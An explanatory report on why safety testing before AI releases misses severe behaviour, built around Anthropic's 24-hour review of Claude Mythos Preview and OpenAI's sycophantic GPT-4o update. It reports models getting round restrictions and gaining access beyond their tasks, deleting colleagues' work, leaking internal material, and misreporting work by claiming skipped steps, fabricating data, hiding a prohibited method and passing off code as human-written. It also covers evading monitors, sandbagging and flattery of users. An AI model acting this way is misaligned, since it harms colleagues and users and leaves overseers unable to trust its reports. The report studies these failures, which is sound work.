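# When Safety Testing Before an AI Release Misses Severe Behaviour

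## What a pre-deployment review is and where it can fail

Companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI develop large language models, which are programs that produce text and computer code. With suitable software around them, these models can also carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Before a company uses a new model internally or releases it to the public, it tests the model for behaviour that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a weapon, breaking into computer systems or deceiving users. The pre-deployment review consists of these tests and the decision that follows them.

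### From snapshot to decision

During training, the developer saves versions of the model at intervals, called snapshots or checkpoints, and a review begins by choosing which one to test. The natural choice is the version the company plans to release, but that version is finished last. In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists testing a model identical or very similar to the released one as good practice. The Forum adds that some developers are trying to test a nearby snapshot and then use automated measurements to confirm that later changes were small, but it does not yet consider these techniques reliable.

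According to the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report that accompanies the model), Anthropic ran its automated tests of chemical and biological weapons skills on several snapshots and reported the highest score on each test. It used an earlier snapshot for slower work, including red-teaming, in which experts probe the model for dangerous abilities, and uplift trials, which measure how much access to a model improves people's performance. Anthropic compared the snapshots' automated scores and concluded that the earlier one was about as capable as the final model in the ways that mattered for risk.

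The next part of a review is its tasks. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. Some tasks measure what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a web browser. Others measure how it behaves when nobody has asked it to misbehave. Anthropic's broadest behavioural test of Mythos Preview started from about 1,150 scenario descriptions and ran 2,300 sessions. In each session, an investigator model played the user and simulated the surroundings, and a judge model then scored Mythos Preview's behaviour.

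The harness is the software that runs a test. It supplies tasks, tools and a computer environment, records what happens and scores it. The scaffold is separate software that lets a model act as an agent, for example by running commands and keeping notes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is a scaffold. Engineers sometimes call a scaffold an "agent harness", which makes the two terms easy to confuse. A test of an agent always measures the model and its scaffold together, so a poor scaffold can make a model look less capable than it will be once users build a better scaffold.

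A run is one attempt by a model at one task, from start to finish. The same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so testers make several. An agent that succeeds on 75% of its runs will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. The chance of seeing a dangerous behaviour at least once, by contrast, rises with every run. The number of runs testers can make depends partly on the review window, which is the time between receiving a working model and the decision to deploy it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a check based mostly on automated tests takes days. A closer assessment of a model near a danger threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first findings need following up.

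Code, another model or a person then scores each run. The scorer can examine the outcome, which is the final state of the environment, or the transcript, which is the full record of the run, including the model's written reasoning if the testers keep it. The two can differ, as when an agent writes that it has booked a flight but the airline's database contains no booking. A model can also get a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, it might delete a failing test instead of fixing the program.

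A score leaves out most of what happened in a run, so reviewers also read transcripts, though never all of them. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of transcripts from targeted tests, and its experts inspected hundreds or thousands by hand. Offline monitoring helps reviewers cover more transcripts by using software to scan them after a run ends and flag bad behaviour for people to examine.

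Finally, the testers write a report and someone decides whether to release the model. At Anthropic, specialists document their findings on catastrophic risk and colleagues comment on them. The Responsible Scaling Officer then determines what the findings mean for the company's overall assessment. The Frontier Model Forum sees value in separating testers from decision-makers, so that the pressures of the project do not fall directly on the testers. The person who decides needs enough authority to stop a release, and takes formal responsibility for whatever risk remains.

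### Typical behaviour and rare behaviour

A few hundred runs show fairly well what a model typically does. If it invents a source in one answer out of ten, 300 runs will contain about 30 examples. They will most likely contain no example of a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

A pre-deployment review can miss rare failures because it tests a model on far fewer requests than the model will receive in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions of queries a day. At that volume, a failure too rare to show up in testing can occur daily. For example, when Anthropic used offline monitoring to check its own staff's use of early versions of Mythos Preview, it found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses,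 and clearly dishonest acts in fewer than 0.0002%, or two in a million.

A model that nearly always refuses a dangerous request will sometimes comply if someone sends it often enough. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given prompt produces the behaviour its elicitation probability, and they find that much of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few prompts where this probability is highest. A small test set probably contains none of those prompts, even if the testers drew it fairly from the same population as real requests, which is one reason a pre-deployment review can miss the behaviour.

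Red-teamers search for rare failures, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) explains that searching for prompts that cause failures does not show how often those failures would occur without the search. Sampling from a fixed population of prompts preserves the frequencies but lacks the statistical resolution to measure very small ones. The paper's method tries to find rare failures and also estimate how often they occur. So far, the researchers have applied it to excessively long and repetitive answers, using artificially constructed prompts, and they warn against reading the resulting probabilities as rates in real use.

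### Two readings of a clean result

If a review finds no instance of some behaviour, the model may not behave that way, or the review may have been unable to detect it. The result looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, readers need to know how many runs the testers made, how closely the tests resembled real use, and the recall of the scoring and monitoring, which is the share of real cases they flag.

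In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) try to narrow the second possibility. They see three weaknesses in the usual tests. The tests cover too few of the ways people use a model, they rely on prompts chosen for being difficult or adversarial, and models sometimes recognise them as tests and behave differently (evaluation awareness). The researchers instead take past conversations between users and an older model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. They argue that when prompts represent real use, coverage depends largely on simulating enough conversations and having an audit sensitive enough to find the misbehaviour in them.

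Williams and colleagues' forecasts tracked the real rates closely across 60 comparisons from three releases (a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but one missed badly. For the model GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses of "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking. The rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the live product, which can exist even when a test uses real people's conversations.

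A score of zero on a capability test also deserves suspicion. Anthropic advises that when one of the most capable models fails a task on every one of many runs, the most likely explanation is a broken task. Someone will probably notice the fault in a programming test, because everyone wants a higher score, but it is easier to miss in a test of weapons skills, where everyone hopes for a zero.

### Five points of failure

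The cases from 2025 and 2026 involve five points at which a review can fail, and some cases involve more than one of them.

1. Too little time or too few runs. A team makes 200 runs of a coding agent over a weekend, and the agent wipes a user's files about once in 5,000 sessions.
2. Tests unlike real use. Testers put single questions to a chatbot that customers will talk to for hours at a stretch.
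3. A fault in the harness or the scoring. A task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the scoring code looks in one particular folder and fails correct work, a fault that Anthropic reports from an audit of the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench.
4. A warning seen but overruled. Two testers report that a new version seems evasive, the scores look fine, and their manager releases it on schedule.
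5. A release that differs from what the testers had. The company rewrites the model's standing instructions after the review and does not repeat the tests.

These failures need different fixes, and more time reliably fixes only the first. Running an unrealistic test ten thousand more times only measures the wrong thing more precisely, and a faulty scorer repeats its mistake on every run. When a manager overrules a warning, the testing has worked and the weakness is in how the company makes decisions. A better test would produce a better warning, but the manager could still overrule it.

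### Internal use comes before the public launch

Most major models have two deployment dates, so a review "before deployment" could mean a review before either one. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff and systems use the model, before or without a public release. Public deployment, if it happens, comes later. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026 and published the system card six weeks later, on 7 April. Even then, the company gave the model only to a small number of partners.

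METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues against timing a review to the public launch. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models from outside the companies, and it uses "pre-deployment" in the narrow sense of "before the public launch". It argues that testing a product just before it goes on sale makes sense when the main danger is to its buyers, as with cars, toys and medical devices. A powerful AI model, however, can endanger people who have never used it while it is still inside the company. Someone may steal the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and use them to cause harm. Employees may misuse the model for their own ends. An agent may also pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers, and this could happen even during training. METR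 compares powerful AI models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society requires strong security long before deployment.

Earlier testing would help with some of these risks more than others. A test before internal use might catch a misbehaving agent, and the company can at least learn from it what a malicious employee could do with the model. Testing cannot prevent theft of the weights, but it can show how well the company should guard them, and the risk lasts as long as the weights exist. A review of the finished snapshot comes too late for an agent that misbehaves during training. METR therefore wants companies, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also wants them to forecast what the next model will be able to do, monitor internally, improve security and disclose more. METR would keep the tests before launch, which it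 considers probably necessary but not sufficient.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, accepts much of the argument. It agrees that autonomous or deceptive behaviour could pose risks before deployment, as could abilities that a sophisticated adversary would steal a model to obtain. It reasons that misuse by people with few resources generally needs a wide release to become a serious concern, so tests for that can wait until closer to the launch.

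In January 2025 all this was an argument about what could happen. A year later, METR assessed the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the four companies' most capable internal models. This pilot assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), is summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) as concluding that the agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. "Plausibly" and "minimal" make this a cautious claim, and METR was in effect examining its own thesis, but few other outsiders have had that kind of access.

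Anthropic's practice has moved in the same direction. With earlier models, staff could start using a snapshot as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready. For Mythos Preview, the company added a separate 24-hour review before widespread internal use for the first time.

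## Claude Mythos Preview: a 24-hour review that missed the worst behaviour

Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview in February 2026 lasted one day, gave the company no reason to stop, and missed the most serious misbehaviour that staff later saw. The main source is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, which explains what the company tested, why it went ahead and what it would do differently. It covers only what the company noticed and chose to publish.

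### Why Anthropic held the model back for a day

Previously, staff could immediately use a new snapshot in agentic coding tools, which let a model read and edit files and run commands. In settings such as "auto mode", software instead of a person decided whether to block an action. A new snapshot could therefore start working inside the company with little supervision and no check beyond the tests run during training.

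Mythos Preview made this riskier because its abilities grew so much during training. Anthropic worried that a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer does not want) might act against the company from inside its systems. Anthropic introduced the 24-hour hold to be more confident that the model would not cause damage when interacting with internal infrastructure.

The hold applied to the first version that was ready to deploy. Only a small group of testers had access, and other staff could not use the model in agentic tools such as Claude Code. Specialists in alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), interpretability (what happens inside a model) and security ran roughly a dozen lightweight checks at the same time. They combined their findings into a single recommendation, which the company's research leadership reviewed before lifting the hold.

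### The checks

Anthropic names eight of the checks, most of them in a single phrase:

- A larger version of the automated behavioural audit, Anthropic's broad test with an investigator model and a judge model.
- A variant of that audit with the model's evaluation awareness suppressed. Researchers find the internal activity that accompanies the recognition of a test and dampen it while the model runs. If the model then behaves worse, its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test.
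- Tests of skills that would help a model evade safeguards, such as completing a hidden second task without alerting a monitor.
- Checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities.
- Measurements of how much the model can work out in a single forward pass, the computation that produces one small piece of text. A model that reasons well in one pass can leave more of its reasoning unwritten, where people who read its transcripts will not see it.
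- A replay of real work. The team ran the model on a week of prompts from Anthropic's internal coding agents, and offline monitoring scanned the results.
- A review of the model's recent behaviour in reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score.
- Red-teaming by security specialists, who looked for any willingness to copy the model's weights out of the company or to steal root cryptographic keys, the master keys on which other security depends.

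Most of these checks test whether a model has something to hide or would take part in an attack. The ordinary audit, the replay and the training review were more likely to reveal the problem Anthropic later had, which was a model doing damage while trying to finish an assigned task.

The replay probably came closest to real use. It resembles the method of Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, who had a new model write the next reply in past conversations. The method is weaker for agents, because a recorded prompt puts the new model in a situation that an older model reached. If the testers collected only the next few actions, they would not have seen what Mythos Preview would have done over several hours on the task.

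### What the review found

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, meaning stable aims of the model's own that would guide its behaviour in many situations, and recommended going ahead with internal deployment. During red-teaming, the model refused to help steal its weights or the root keys, even under pressure. In one case, testers gave it malicious standing instructions, and it told the user about them instead of following them.

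But the one-day review also found that the snapshot was clearly better than its predecessor at completing hidden tasks without alerting a monitor. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report on harm that the model might cause by acting on its own, gives results from one test of this skill. In runs with long written reasoning, Mythos Preview completed the hidden task unnoticed about 3.8% of the time, while earlier models almost never did. The review also found much stronger reasoning in a single forward pass, which makes it more plausible that a model could plan something harmful without writing the plan down.

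The snapshot also claimed to have completed steps it had skipped, made up input data, and knowingly submitted incorrect proofs for difficult mathematics problems. Anthropic notes that the model's competence made these falsehoods harder to spot in transcripts, though testers could still detect them.

A reviewer could reasonably conclude from these results that the model needed close supervision but didn't have to be kept from staff. It had refused the most dangerous requests, and its dishonesty was about the quality of its work. The leadership lifted the block, and staff began using the model on 24 February.

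### What staff saw afterwards

Anthropic published the system card six weeks later, and by then it had observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. Nearly all of them, including the most severe, involved versions before the final one.

An employee once asked the model to prepare some code-related material, and the model posted it on a public web page. The employee had not wanted this, and outsiders could now see internal technical material.

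In another incident, a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. Despite specific warnings to be careful, it shut down all the similar evaluations that colleagues were running.

Some early versions also hid what they had done. During internal testing, one version accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a method its instructions prohibited. Instead of reporting this, it tried to solve the question independently and reasoned that its final answer should not be too accurate. Someone who read only that answer would have had no reason to suspect that the version had used a prohibited method.

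Anthropic is fairly confident that the model had no hidden goal and was trying to complete the tasks people had given it, but by means they would not have accepted. If so, the one-day review was right on its central finding, although a model can publish confidential material or destroy a colleague's work without any hostile aim.

Offline monitoring gives a sense of how rare the behaviour was. The figures count completions (single responses by the model) or whole transcripts:

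| Behaviour | Rate in monitored internal use | Seen in the final version? |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get round restrictions | Under 0.01% of completions | Yes, to a lesser extent |
| Clear dishonesty | Under 0.0002% of completions | No clear case |
| Sharing confidential material through services that outsiders can reach | Under 0.0002% of completions | Yes |
| Clear cover-ups | Under one in a million Claude Code transcripts | No clear case |

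The model's attempts to get around restrictions were never subtle and often failed. They were most common when it lacked the access it needed for a task, or when faulty tools stopped it from finishing. When asked to find flaws in a piece of software, early versions occasionally inserted flaws themselves and dishonestly presented them as discoveries. Anthropic saw this only in isolated test environments, not in its actual software.

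Someone using the model for a long job would be more likely to encounter the behaviour than these percentages suggest, because an agent may produce a hundred completions in one session. If 0.01% of completions contained an attempt to get round a restriction, and the attempts were spread evenly, about one in a hundred such sessions would include an attempt. The true rate could be lower, because Anthropic gives only an upper limit, or higher, because the monitor counts only the cases it detects.

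### Why the review missed them

In a later retrospective, Anthropic identified several improvements but named only one: the team should have rehearsed the tests and red-teaming on an even earlier snapshot, so that it could find and fix problems before the 24 hours began. Anthropic does not list the technical problems that arose or say how much time they took, but even a two-hour fault would use up a twelfth of a one-day review. A rehearsal would be easy to arrange, since developers save snapshots throughout training anyway, but it would only have helped the existing tests run smoothly.

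Those tests had a more basic weakness in simulating long sessions, which the company most wanted to examine. For a session lasting hours, the audit's investigator model might have to invent hundreds of consistent files, error messages and command results. Anthropic says that its auditor has difficulty faking very long transcripts, and that the audits run during training had the same difficulty imitating long sessions on networked computers. Running the same audit for more hours would have produced more short or unconvincing sessions.

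Anthropic has since improved the audit. The investigator can now connect the tested model to real tools on isolated computers, give it copies of the company's own code, and start from records of real staff sessions. The company still finds it hard to assess behaviour in these settings without actually deploying the model.

Many of the worst behaviours were also rare, so the team would have needed many transcripts to see them. If a behaviour occurs in one completion in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 completions has a 37% chance of containing no example. With staff across the company using the model, there were a few dozen significant incidents in six weeks, or roughly one a day. At that rate, even if everyone had used it normally during the 24-hour hold, they might have seen one incident or none, and a small group of testers would probably have seen none.

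The restriction on access also limited what the testers could see. Across a whole company, people give a model many kinds of work, with different tools, permissions and faults. Anthropic acknowledges a tension between limiting a model to a small group and exposing it to that variety. Keeping the restriction longer would help only slightly, because the same few people would mostly keep doing the same few kinds of work. Replaying other people's prompts gives testers some of the variety without giving more people access.

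Finally, Anthropic says the team concentrated on the most blatant failures partly because the window was short. This was sensible with only one day, because a model that would steal its own weights is a more urgent problem than one that sometimes deletes too much. But it left little time to follow up a small oddity in a long transcript. Of the five causes, more time would most directly have addressed this one and the rarity of the behaviour.

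Similar behaviour had appeared during training. In Anthropic's review of several hundred thousand training transcripts, the model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Software flagged about 0.2% of episodes for a broader pattern, in which the model gained more access than its task allowed. An episode is a whole attempt at a task, so these figures are not directly comparable with the rates per completion. Anthropic had noticed some behaviour of this general kind before it gave the model to staff and was concerned, but could not tell how the behaviour would carry over to real use.

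Comparison with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was falsely reassuring. All the versions of Mythos Preview that staff used seemed to pose less risk than Opus 4.6 on every test that isolated the model's inclinations from its abilities. Anthropic attributes the added danger to the model's greater ability and to the way people used it. Staff trusted it with harder tasks and checked on it less often, so each rare failure could do more harm. A review that checks only whether a new model misbehaves less often than the last one will miss this danger.

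### A failed review, or a coarse one?

There is a good case that the review failed, because its stated purpose was to gain assurance against damage to internal infrastructure, and the model went on to disrupt internal work and leak internal material. The review also tested long agentic sessions too lightly, even though these had worried Anthropic most. The company admits it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first deployed them, and says this kind of surprise "sets a concerning precedent".

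Anthropic nevertheless considers the review worth having, and describes it as a coarse go/no-go check on the most acute risks of internal deployment. Monitored use by staff is meant to catch what the check misses, and the company's risk assessment relies heavily on it. Anthropic treats data from real internal work as its main protection against a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. It also relies more on that data than on audits to find misbehaviour that appears only in narrow circumstances. This approach had some success with Mythos Preview, because internal use revealed the reckless behaviour and the company changed the training before it gave the final version to partners.

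That defence depends on the monitoring, which had gaps. A monitor built on Claude Opus 4.6 read most of the agentic work that staff gave the model. A software filter then discarded about 95% of one monitor's flags, leaving researchers with around 30 summaries a week from it. In two incidents, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both, but the filter did not pass them on to researchers. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the filter prioritised signs of catastrophic risk.

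The filter and the 24-hour review both concentrated on signs of a dangerous or scheming model, but much of the damage came from a careless one. Monitoring should make up for what a review misses, so if both can miss the same kind of case, together they give less protection than they seem to.

In offline monitoring, transcripts are checked only after the model has acted, and better filtering cannot change that. The delay is often acceptable inside a company, where staff can restart an evaluation or restore a file, but monitoring is much less useful once confidential material is on a public web page. Anthropic accepts that offline monitoring is unsuitable for irreversible harm, and that its methods for blocking actions in advance are stronger against some dangers than others.

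The 24-hour review was a coarse but useful check on whether the model was likely to turn on the company, and nothing that staff later saw contradicts its answer. But it gave far too little evidence on whether the model would cause damage during ordinary work, which it was also meant to assess. A company that knows its check is coarse can set broad limits on the model's use, for example by letting staff use it only where they can easily reverse a mistake. In April, Anthropic similarly urged its outside partners not to deploy the model where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

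Anthropic also reports that it found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. For instance, its checks failed to catch every faulty training task in time, and some scoring code could read the model's private reasoning. The company does not think these errors create significant safety risks with a model of this ability, but it says the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable future models. It rates the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models.

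Outside critics Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from the case in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, arguing that testing before deployment is still necessary but can no longer be the centre of a developer's efforts to control its models. They want developers to shift their emphasis to staged deployment, live monitoring of models, incident procedures, and repeated decisions on whether to keep using each model.

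Anthropic already did part of this when it gave the model to a few testers, then to staff, and then to a small number of partners. The call for live data and repeated decisions goes further. Live data could let staff stop an action before it finished, and requiring repeated authorisation would force the company to reconsider its original approval after a serious incident. Early tests would remain just as important, because someone would still have to decide how much access to allow at the first stage.

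Verma and Tkeshelashvili also object to Anthropic's explanation of how its best-behaved model could be its riskiest. The company compares the model to a skilled mountain guide, who can endanger clients more than a novice does because the clients follow the guide onto harder climbs. The critics reply that people can choose whether to climb a mountain, whereas those who depend on AI systems are more like passengers on an aeroplane. This objection doesn't refute Anthropic's main point, that greater ability can add more risk than greater care removes. But it does raise the question of who bears the risk, since the colleagues who lost their evaluations had not asked the model to do anything.

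### How Anthropic changed the training

Anthropic adjusted the training several times after the first incidents. Anthropic says it added several reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with tools and a scoring method. These tasks give the model chances to acquire permissions it should not have, delete things while cleaning up or getting past an obstacle, or do far more than anyone asked, and they penalise it when it does. Some tasks begin after the misbehaviour has already happened and train the model to admit what went wrong and avoid making it worse.

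Training a model to stop a behaviour can teach it to hide the behaviour instead, or to behave well only in situations that resemble the tests. Anthropic took some precautions against both. The new tasks give no reward for finishing the job, because such a reward could favour a model that finished it by discreetly breaking the rules. The developers deliberately made the tasks unlike the company's evaluations and did not use evaluation scores to refine them. They also did not try to copy the internal settings where the incidents had occurred, so a later version that behaved better in those settings would be applying what it had learned elsewhere.

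Anthropic believes that training on too few situations of this kind was an important cause of the original behaviour. It says that mistakes in how it built some environments may also have contributed, and it is dealing with those separately.

Anthropic reports that the final version improved. The company has not seen it repeat the severe misbehaviour or the attempts at deception, though it still takes reckless shortcuts in many lower-stakes situations. The clearest complaint from staff was that it kept working on a task when it should have stopped and waited for a person.

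There are two reasons to be cautious about the improvement. The final version had been in use for less than six weeks when Anthropic published these results, a short time to look for behaviour as rare as the cover-ups. Some of the audit's new scenarios also continue real sessions in which Claude Opus 4.6 or an early Mythos Preview had behaved badly. A newer model that misbehaved just as seriously, but in different situations, would look safer on these scenarios than it was. Anthropic acknowledges this bias and does not think it affected the comparison much.

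### Later models

Anthropic said in April that it would repeat the review before deploying future models internally, with rehearsals and more tests inside the software its agents actually use. In June it published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and in July its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Unlike the card for Mythos Preview, neither has a heading in its table of contents for a review before internal use. Anthropic may have held such reviews and described them under other headings. The tables of contents alone don't show whether it did, how long any later review lasted, or what it found.

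Both cards have sections on internal use. The behaviour that the February review missed has persisted. Mythos 5, which shares its weights with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, scored slightly worse than Mythos Preview on alignment tests overall. Anthropic reports that it still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. In one of the company's examples of the model's shortcomings, the model tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

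Monitoring of Opus 5 during internal use caught the model occasionally trying to get round network restrictions or the software that blocks unsafe requests, and more rarely trying to gain illegitimate access to a service. According to Anthropic, such attempts appeared in under 0.01% of the responses it monitored, about as often as with Mythos 5, and the model was trying to complete the user's task each time. Opus 5 also scored better on the automated behavioural audit than any Claude model so far. In April, Anthropic had similarly called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date.

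## GPT-4o in April 2025: good test results and a warning overruled

Anthropic's reviewers had one day to find behaviour that turned out to be rare. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had released a version of GPT-4o with a fault so common that users complained almost immediately. Some of OpenAI's testers had sensed that something was wrong, but the company released the model anyway because the test results looked good.

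OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published the fullest account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It adds detail to OpenAI's account and conflicts with it on one important point.

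### Why flattery was a safety matter

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek a person's approval at the expense of everything else. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model may make its answers look better to the person judging them without improving them. The updated GPT-4o praised almost anything. For example, it told someone who had jokingly proposed opening a café for soggy cereal that the plan had potential.

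According to OpenAI, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. This matters much more when a user is ill or in distress. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. OpenAI later said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

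The behaviour also broke OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which tells them not to be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that he found it concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

### How the training went wrong

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec. Developers choose how much each signal counts.

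The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. The primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. If the primary signal makes up 90% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.54. If it makes up only half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.55, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

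OpenAI calls this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI's account includes no experiment that removes one change at a time, so readers can't tell from it how much the thumbs data contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's internal investigation similarly concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

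### What each part of the review could see

The offline evaluations used fixed sets of prompts to measure the model's mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations used to approve a release specifically measured sycophancy, so a model could become much more flattering without failing one. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

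OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to quit a job has no malicious intent, and an encouraging answer contains nothing forbidden. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. It had some tests for deception and hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods), but used them mainly to track progress rather than to block launches. For its most advanced models, the company adds red-teaming and checks for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, neither of which is designed to find excessive praise.

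The hands-on testing had the best chance of finding the problem. Before each launch, people who know the Model Spec well talk to the model and judge how it feels to use, in sessions OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some testers said the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team thought the version felt off, too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if those discussions never reached the formal test results. But if the people deciding on the release knew of them, they overruled a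 correct diagnosis and not just a vague feeling.

### Why the live comparison could not catch it

OpenAI's other source of evidence was an A/B test, in which a company randomly gives some users a new version of a product while others keep the old one, and compares how the two groups respond. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups probably comes from the product rather than the users. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and patterns of use.

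Several candidate versions reached this stage, and the one known internally as HH did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

These results may well have been accurate, but they measured users' immediate reactions, while a safety review asks whether the model could cause harm. If ChatGPT praises a poor business plan, the user may press thumbs-up and come back the next day. If the business fails a year later, the test doesn't record it. A fault that people enjoy at the time therefore raises the score, and adding more users to the test only makes the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

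The test was also too similar to the training. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings to train the model and again to judge whether it had improved. Any tendency to win approval by flattery would help the model in both training and testing. An independent check would have needed to measure something the training did not reward, such as whether the model contradicted users who were wrong.

Two things may explain why a version so popular in the test caused such an outcry. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement after the rollback, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A compliment that is pleasant at first can become irritating with repetition. The test's averages could also have hidden a minority who strongly disliked the new personality, since the complaints came from what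 Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's most vocal users.

OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer and writer Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests override the testers' vibe checks.

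The decision was not absurd, since a company that stopped every release when someone felt uneasy would release very little. But OpenAI could have tested the update further before choosing whether to release or abandon it. The testers could have written a few dozen prompts that invited flattery, such as bad plans and mistaken beliefs, and compared the old and new versions' answers. If the fault was as common as users found it to be, this would probably have exposed it within a day. The rules on releases should settle who has the power to insist on such a test.

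### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to:

- approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
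- in some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI published the sycophancy measurements three months later in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On an offline test where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In a random sample of responses from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had improved its method by measuring sycophancy directly instead of asking whether users liked the answers.

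However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. A model trained this way might become less sycophantic, or it might learn subtler flattery that the score doesn't detect. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes this objection in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. He accepts that less blatant flattery is a large improvement in the short term, but worries that flattery people don't notice is more dangerous.

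OpenAI's later system cards report less about sycophancy. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) give no score for it, and the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has no section on it. OpenAI may still run the test internally, but readers cannot use these cards to compare the newer models' sycophancy with GPT-5's.

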